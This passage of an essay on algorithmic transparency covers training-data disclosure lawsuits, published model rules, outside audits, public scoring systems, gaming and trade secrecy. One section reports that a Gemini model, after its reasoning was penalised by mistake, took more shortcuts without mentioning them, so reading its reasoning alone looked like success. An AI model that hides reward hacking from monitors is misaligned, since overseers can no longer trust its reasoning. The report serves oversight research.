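At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law, so a decision would not settle xAI's main claims. Popular AI writes that the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the law. The article describes action against a company with an inadequate summary only as a possibility.

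The filings weaken both sides' arguments. xAI warns that the law gives rivals a "roadmap", but a rival could learn little from the four kinds of source OpenAI lists, and xAI's own disclosure names similarly broad groups. California can cite these general filings as evidence that the burden is light, but their generality also makes it harder to believe that customers can use them to trace a model's biases. If the court upholds the law because it requires only generalities, the state may find it difficult to demand more detail later.

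### Published rules for how a model should behave

Companies are more open about how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, describes the behaviour the company wants from its models. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) calls faithfulness the foundation. OpenAI wants models to serve what people value, within firm limits that it sets and subject to human oversight. It also wants them to ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people want.

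OpenAI also removed much of its detailed guidance on style, explaining that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The company states its aims and gives a reason for changing how it expresses them, which is more than the data summaries offer. But readers can check whether a model follows a specific style rule more easily than whether it shows "care".

Less is public about how the document shapes training. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes one method for teaching a model its safety rules. A model given the relevant rules writes answers and its reasoning about how the rules apply. A second model, also given the rules, grades the results. The company then trains a new model on the best examples, with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall them. In a further stage, the new model practises,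 and a model given the rules again grades its work.

Written rules can affect a model, but the examples and grades used in training determine what it learns when values conflict. Suppose someone asks for help rewriting an advertisement for a used car so that it leaves out a fault. Faithfulness to the seller's intent favours helping, while honesty and the buyer's interests favour refusing or mentioning the fault. The Model Spec shows which values OpenAI wants the model to consider. To find out how strongly training favoured one of them, readers would need the grades for similar requests, which OpenAI does not appear to publish. The company says it is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter, so how it uses the new text in training is still changing.

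### A penalty applied by mistake

Developers sometimes penalise a model for taking shortcuts, such as finding a way to pass a test without doing the task. In October 2026, Google published an unusually informative account of applying such a penalty by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports that in one training run, Google accidentally applied the penalty to the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

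The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only its reasoning would have mistaken this for success. Google gave this result as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Readers can learn from this account what Google chose, why, and what happened when it chose differently. Few other documents from AI companies include all three. The account covers one run at one company, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But Google could provide it without publishing its data or its model, and other developers can use the lesson.

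### An assessment with its evidence removed

Companies can also show their records to an outside assessor. The evaluator METR examined internal data from Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to help from AI.

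METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have METR's estimate but cannot check most of the evidence that persuaded METR.

The public still learned something from the assessment. METR separately criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration, which would have been hard to judge without access to the company. Readers also know that important evidence exists and who withheld it because METR reported the redactions, whereas a company can leave a result out of a system card without anyone noticing.

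### The reasons companies give for withholding information

xAI sued to protect the commercial value of its data, whereas Anthropic justified its redactions by arguing that publication could speed up AI development elsewhere. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4. Outsiders cannot easily tell which motive matters more, because secrecy serves both.

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits are another reason companies disclose little about their training data. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025) reports that in December 2025 an OpenAI lawyer urged California legislators not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data. The lawyer pointed to the industry's growing cooperation with copyright holders, such as OpenAI's contract with the Associated Press, and asked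 legislators to focus on harmful uses such as deepfakes. Such contracts may help large publishers, but an illustrator without one would still not know whether a company had used their work.

Some companies had more ordinary reasons for not taking part in the transparency index. One said its team was too busy, and another did not consider itself an AI developer. A third said that this kind of transparency did not suit companies that sell mainly to other businesses. Yet the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that business-focused companies earned around five times as many points as other companies for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind their models.

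## What the cases share, where they differ, and how much should be disclosed

For each of the eight cases, the table lists the choice that probably mattered most to the people affected. Identifying that choice is partly a matter of judgement, because hardly anyone has compared all the options. The next three columns show whether the choice is stated, reasoned and tested.

| Case | What was disclosed | Decisive choice | Stated | Reasoned | Tested | How outsiders learned of it |
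|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | Development reports, variables, weights on request | One label per household, based on the highest score | Yes | Barely | By outside auditors | The reports, then the county's own data |
| French family benefits | Code, weights, an explanatory note, minutes | The target of 600 euros over six months | Yes | In part | No | The note and the minutes |
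| American credit refusals | A few main reasons per applicant | The lender's approval threshold | No | No | No | They generally have not |
| SCHUFA | Twelve criteria and their points | Each company's cut-off | No | No | No | They generally have not |
| LIME and SHAP | How much each input moved one output | The target of the model | No | No | No | From other documents, if at all |
| New York hiring audits | Results by sex and race | What the tool predicts | No | No | No | They generally have not |
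| X's feed | Code and, at times, the action weights | The weights for likes, replies and other actions | Yes | Rarely | By outsiders, in simulation | The published code |
| Language models | Data summaries, system cards, rules of behaviour | Which texts to train on, and how often | Vaguely | Vaguely | Not publicly | Company summaries and a leak |

None of these organisations has published a test of the choice in the third column. Outsiders ran the two tests that exist. Builders test the choices they expect people to attack. Allegheny's developers, for example, ran their model with and without race and published both results. But they published no comparison of different ways to show the score to staff, a choice that the auditors later found made a large difference to Black households.

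The form of a disclosure also affects which choices it reveals. A published program includes its weights because it needs them to run, but it need not include its target, the rejected variables or anyone's reasons. Those became public only where staff wrote a separate account of their work, as they did in Allegheny and later in France.

In credit and hiring, two organisations often share the decision. SCHUFA publishes its points, but the phone company sets the cut-off. A software company decides what a hiring tool predicts, but the employer publishes the audit. Both organisations can meet their legal duties without telling the applicant what determined the outcome.

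Most systems are probably less open than these. *State of the Evidence* (Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido, 2023) reviews research on algorithmic transparency from 2015 to 2022. In one study it covers, Brauneis and Goodman sent 42 records requests about six programmes used by American governments. Only Allegheny County supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about its development. In another, Fink collected 73 requests that mentioned an algorithm or source code, and agencies handed over the algorithm or code in 21 cases.

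### Building a score as making a rule

In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), the law professor Strandburg compares people who build decision tools with officials who write regulations. A legislature sets a goal, such as protecting children. Officials turn that goal into criteria, which caseworkers or judges apply to individuals. Someone who decides that a model will predict foster care placements is also setting criteria, even if everyone in the office considers the decision technical.

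American federal agencies already have to explain such work. An agency that proposes a regulation must normally publish it with the supporting data and reasoning, and invite comments. With the final version, it must answer the main criticisms and explain why it rejected other options. Judges often lack the expertise to assess the substance, so they examine the agency's record for signs of careless or illogical work, and can strike the regulation down if they find any.

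Strandburg would apply the same duties to the parts of a tool that people can explain. The agency would publish the target, the variables, the criteria it had automated and how staff should combine the score with other information. Its supporting record would describe the training data and the tests. She would not let agencies withhold any of this as a trade secret, though the data themselves would normally stay confidential to protect privacy. The French agency said it had analysed alternatives to the 600-euro threshold but did not name them, which would not meet this standard.

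She concedes that when a model is too complex to follow, as a large neural network is, people can't imagine the unusual cases in which it would go wrong, the way they can with an ordinary rule. This is true however well its builders document the target and the data. She would still allow such models in some fields and let the public decide whether their benefits justify this loss.

Having to write down their reasons also helps people notice gaps in their own arguments. But the American procedure has known weaknesses. Most proposed regulations attract few comments from individuals, and well-funded groups are better equipped to respond.

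### Seeing a system and governing it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018) that people who can see into a system do not necessarily understand it, let alone control it. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay on governments' use of AI, quotes their conclusion that "transparency alone cannot create accountable systems". Ananny and Crawford argue that reformers also have to look at the political and social setting in which people use a system.

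Several of the cases support them. Some of SCHUFA's critics knew exactly which rule had lowered their scores and could do nothing about it. Allegheny's auditors published their findings on the effects of the household label in 2023, but the county's research review a year later did not mention their work. The manufacturer of the American health-care algorithm, however, changed its target when researchers presented comparable evidence. Publication gave critics an argument in the last two cases but did not oblige anyone to act on it.

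This is a reason to supplement disclosure with other powers rather than to disclose less. Allegheny's auditors could not have measured the label's effect without the county's data. The Knight Institute essay also objects to leaving oversight to experts and companies, because the public then has no say in how its government uses AI. One study of American federal agencies found that nearly half of 157 uses of AI came from commercial vendors or partnerships with private companies. Records laws often do not cover what those companies hold, so the essay recommends that governments make openness a condition of their contracts.

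### Are people held to the same standard?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues raise a different objection, that people apply a double standard to humans and machines. People generally accept the reasons humans give for their decisions but ask to see the inner workings of a machine. Yet nobody can trace how a judge reached a sentence or a loan officer came to distrust an applicant, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations.

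They have a point about some of the laws described earlier. New York employers must publish impact ratios for their software but not for their human recruiters, whose ratios might be worse. If disclosure rules burden organisations only when they use algorithms, some may go back to human decisions that are less consistent and harder to study.

Strandburg answers the general claim that humans are "black boxes" too. The law requires officials to give reasons because nobody can read their minds and because they make mistakes. Those reasons were never meant to be an accurate account of their thoughts. When many people in an institution contribute to a decision, there is no single mind to describe.

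Her reply is convincing for choices of target, data and threshold. People made those choices, so asking for their reasons treats them as the law already treats people who write regulations. It is fairer to accuse someone of a double standard if they insist on following every calculation in a neural network. American credit law largely avoids the double standard because it entitles refused applicants to reasons whether a person or a model made the decision.

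### What an applicant can and cannot game

Organisations more often defend secrecy by arguing that people will exploit what they learn. A tax cheat who knows which returns attract an audit can file one that avoids it. Uber drivers used online forums to coordinate and manipulate the system that manages their work, and the company kept changing the system to close the loopholes.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) sets four conditions that must all hold before a disclosure can make gaming seriously worse. The score must be an imperfect enough proxy to leave room for manipulation. The disclosure must concern something that people can change. Changing it must be worthwhile for them. The change must also improve their score without making them more deserving of the result. A borrower who starts paying bills on time to gain points meets the second and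 third conditions but not the fourth.

They illustrate this with a charity that wants to hire people who are devoted to community service. Applicants who don't care about the work can easily qualify if the charity favours anyone who has volunteered for ten hours, but hardly any would volunteer ten hours a week for five years just to get the job. The longer requirement is more accurate and harder to fake. Cofone and Strandburg think accurate proxies are generally hard to fake, but they allow for exceptions. For example, police who know where a gang meets can identify its members very well until the gang finds out and moves.

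The conditions lead to different conclusions about different parts of the same system. The table shows the results of applying them to facts from the cases and to one invented pass mark.

| What people learn | Can they change it? | Would changing it be gaming? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults cost points (SCHUFA) | Yes, by paying | No, they become more reliable customers |
| An old bank account earns points (SCHUFA) | Only by keeping one open | Partly, if they no longer use it |
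| Repeated downward corrections of over 150 euros a month raise the risk (France) | Yes, by correcting less | Yes, if they are hiding income; honest claimants could lose benefits |
| A juvenile probation record counts (Allegheny) | No | Not possible |
| The model predicts overpayments of at least 600 euros (France) | No | Not possible |
| The model learned from 12,000 random checks (France) | No | Not possible |
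| A phone company requires 720 points (invented) | No, but they learn how many points they need | Depends on how they gain the points |

Cofone and Strandburg call a system's objectives, training data and model type "impossible to game", because only the designers control them. The 600-euro threshold in the French target, for example, only sorted the past cases from which the model learned. Two claimants with the same recorded circumstances therefore get the same score, even if one was overpaid by 590 euros and the other by 610. A cheat might infer from the threshold which sums interest the agency, but could not use it to lower a score.

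It is harder to decide whether to disclose thresholds. Applicants cannot change the pass mark, but knowing it tells them how much they need to change in their application. This would help an honest applicant who falls just short, but it would also help a spammer get past a filter. Publishing a pass mark does little harm if people cannot easily fake the inputs. If they can, the organisation could still publish how many people fall on each side of the threshold and how those numbers would change if the threshold were different.

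There is little evidence that people game government algorithms, and Valderrama and colleagues found no reported cases in the work they reviewed. This is only weak reassurance, because agencies kept many of these algorithms secret and people who game them successfully have no reason to report it.

### How well trade secrecy fits a scoring system

The other common defence is that rivals could copy a disclosed system without paying to develop it, which would discourage companies from investing in better ones. Cofone and Strandburg accept the principle but think it applies poorly to scoring systems. A trade secret tends to last roughly long enough to reward the investment, because competitors can normally buy the product and take it apart, or invent the same thing themselves. A lender's model isn't for sale, and it is hard to reconstruct because its decisions are scattered among thousands of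 applicants and often only the lender knows who repaid. The secret may therefore last much longer than the lender needs to recover its costs.

The commercial argument for secrecy is weakest for governments. An agency that builds its own system, as France's did, has no competitors to fear. A company that builds one to order can include the development costs in its price. A company that sells an accurate, ready-made score in a competitive market has a better case for secrecy, but it could still reveal its target without giving rivals a working model. SCHUFA went further and published the points for one of its scores.

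A record of rejected alternatives is more sensitive than a target, because rivals could learn from it which experiments had failed and avoid the expense of repeating them. A private company could reasonably ask to show the full record to a regulator and publish only a summary. A public agency would have a harder time justifying that.

### When secrecy serves the public, and when it serves the organisation

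Cofone and Strandburg doubt that organisations can be trusted to weigh these dangers themselves. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which someone who acts for another person has their own interests and knows things the other cannot check. Here the principal is the public, and the agents are public bodies and private companies in fields such as credit, housing and employment, where the law restricts companies' decisions on the public's behalf. Many companies would say that they answer to their owners instead, and Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that how far companies' duties should extend is contested.

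An organisation that designs a system can have different interests from the people the system affects. It may settle for a proxy that is cheap to measure because the resulting errors mostly harm other people. It may also concentrate on avoiding the errors that attract blame. A court official, for example, may worry more about one released defendant who commits a crime than about many who stay in jail unnecessarily.

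Disclosure exposes the organisation to the risk of embarrassment and lawsuits, while the benefits of scrutiny go mostly to others. Officials who want to hide careless work are more likely to cite trade secrets or the risk of people gaming the system than to admit their real reason. Officials with genuine concerns would cite the same risks.

To tell these claims apart, Cofone and Strandburg would first look at a system's error profile, which records how often it wrongly denies people a good outcome and how often it wrongly grants one, separately for each group. An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. If one group makes up about 22% of the people scored, a system that is wrong 10% of the time overall could be wrong for 35% of that group and 3% of everyone else.

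| Error profile | When secrecy may serve the public | What suggests that it serves the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors in any group | A company must recover its investment, or people could easily break the link between the score and what it measures | A demand for more secrecy than either reason requires |
| Many errors of both kinds | Almost never | Any appeal to gaming or innovation |
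| A moderate number, evenly spread | People could cheaply fake some inputs | No explanation of why gaming is likelier than the correction of errors |
| A moderate number, unevenly spread | Sometimes, for details that people could exploit | No good reason for the imbalance |

The kind of error also matters. Suppose an agency wrongly approves many applications but opposes disclosure because applicants might cheat. Cheating would lead to more wrongful approvals, which the agency already tolerates, so its objection deserves suspicion.

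Cofone and Strandburg propose disclosure in stages. An organisation would first disclose its error profile and its results by group, and might also have to publish its target and data sources. If the figures looked bad and it could not justify them, it would have to reveal more. Details that people could misuse could go only to auditors, a regulator or a court. They suggest that policymakers might ban a system if the organisation had no error profile for it.

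The option of partial disclosure weakens many arguments for secrecy. A tax agency may have good reason to hide the signs of fraud that its model looks for, since people could use them to game the system. That risk does not justify hiding the model's target, its error rates or the number of audits the agency can afford, so the agency can withhold the signs and publish the rest.

However, the first stage could miss a badly chosen target. Cofone and Strandburg want organisations to measure errors against the decision that would be right for society, but accept that organisations often have to use the data they hold. The American health-care algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, so an error profile based on cost would have looked fine. Results by group would not have helped either, unless they also compared how ill the patients were. Black patients made up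 12% of the patients in the study and nearly 18% of those the hospital automatically put forward, which on its own looks like an advantage.

New York has a version of the first stage but no later stages. Under a staged system, employers with an impact ratio below 0.8 would have had to explain the ratio or disclose more.

### Four remedies applied to the cases

Reformers have proposed several ways to bring design choices into the open. The table compares what four of them could have revealed.

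| Remedy | What it could have revealed | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A record of rejected alternatives | Why Allegheny chose a single household label, which thresholds the French agency considered, and which other criteria SCHUFA tried | Choices that nobody noticed making |
| Published tests of other targets and thresholds | Which French households would move up the list under a 1,000-euro target, or whom a lender would accept with another pass mark | Alternatives that nobody ran |
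| Access for auditors | What New York's hiring tools predict, as well as the effects that auditors did find in Allegheny | Evidence that the auditors cannot obtain or publish |
| Consultation before the design is fixed | Objections to the French target while staff could still easily test another one | Effects that people cannot foresee without results |

Recording alternatives takes little effort if the team does it while working. Each time the target changed, someone would note the old and new versions, the date and the reason. The company Passi and Barocas studied could have kept such a log even though no single person chose its target. A reader would then have seen that the team settled on a credit score of 500 largely because of the data it had, but not which customers gained or lost from that decision.

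Only a test can do that, and the number of possible tests grows quickly. Three targets, three thresholds and two ways of displaying the score make 18 versions. Changing one thing at a time from the version in use would require only five extra versions: two with other targets, two with other thresholds and one with another display. But this can miss effects that depend on a combination of choices. In the example of the three households, the choice of target mattered when the agency could make one check but not when it could make two. Organisations could also pick alternatives that make their own choice look harmless, so outsiders should propose some of them.

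Auditors with access to the data can choose their own tests, as they did in Allegheny. But they depend on whoever pays for the work and controls the data. Anthropic, for example, redacted much of METR's evidence. Cofone and Strandburg warn that auditors and regulators can also become unreliable agents of the public, and advise paying attention to how auditors are funded.

Consultation is most useful early. When the French agency's working group discussed a 1,000-euro target, the finished model was only about ten weeks from release. If someone had suggested that target while the staff were still choosing variables, the staff could have run both targets side by side.

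Valderrama and colleagues summarise Baykurt's research comparing different approaches in two American cities. New York published a directory of its agencies' automated tools with brief descriptions. It involved few citizens and soon went out of date. A 2017 ordinance requires Seattle to list surveillance technologies, including those it is considering buying, and to invite comments and get the council's approval before acquiring them. Seattle must also report regularly on their effects on different groups. Baykurt prefers Seattle's approach but thinks it still gives too little attention to the power of the companies that sell these systems.

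Published tests would have revealed more than the other three remedies about who gets which outcome. They would work best if outsiders helped choose the alternatives and auditors could reproduce the results. A small agency may not be able to afford this for every choice, but it could start with the target and the threshold.

### Evidence on what disclosure achieves

Valderrama and colleagues examined 41 works and concluded that "little is known about the impacts or outcomes of algorithmic transparency". Most of the experiments they found measured trust. In one, Grimmelikhuijsen asked 897 Dutch people to imagine that an algorithm had helped refuse a visa or select a home for a welfare fraud search. Participants considered the algorithm more trustworthy when it came with an explanation. Access to the code and data had a weaker effect, which appeared only in the welfare case.

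Schiff and colleagues gave 1,460 American adults invented stories about algorithms in child welfare and the courts. People rated the government lower when nobody could explain the algorithm, and lower still when the algorithm was biased. But more information can also reduce trust. Schmidt and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative with a model's help. When people also saw important words highlighted or the model's confidence score, they trusted the model less, mainly when it was right, and made more mistakes.

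These three experiments are a poor guide to whether disclosure improves decisions, because none measured whether an agency changed its system or treated people more fairly afterwards.

The consultancy BritainThinks asked 36 members of the British public to help design a transparency standard for government algorithms. They wanted everything to be available, but did not want to read it all. They settled on a short summary that agencies would offer unprompted and a fuller account for anyone who looked for it. The government adopted a similar arrangement. As participants learned more, they came to trust a system for allocating police officers, but some remained sceptical of one for recruiting staff. In a separate set of 16 interviews with police staff and companies about the standard, one person worried that people would learn enough to become concerned but not enough to be reassured.

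The health-care algorithm is better evidence of a practical effect, because its manufacturer changed the target after researchers tested it. But the change followed from unusual access to data and a cooperative company, so it is little guide to what a general duty to publish would achieve.

The review by Valderrama and colleagues covers work only up to 2022, before New York enforced its audit law, Twitter published its code or California required summaries of training data. Researchers could learn more from laws that take effect at different times for different organisations. They could compare how often organisations change their targets, and how many wrong decisions they make, before and after disclosure becomes mandatory.
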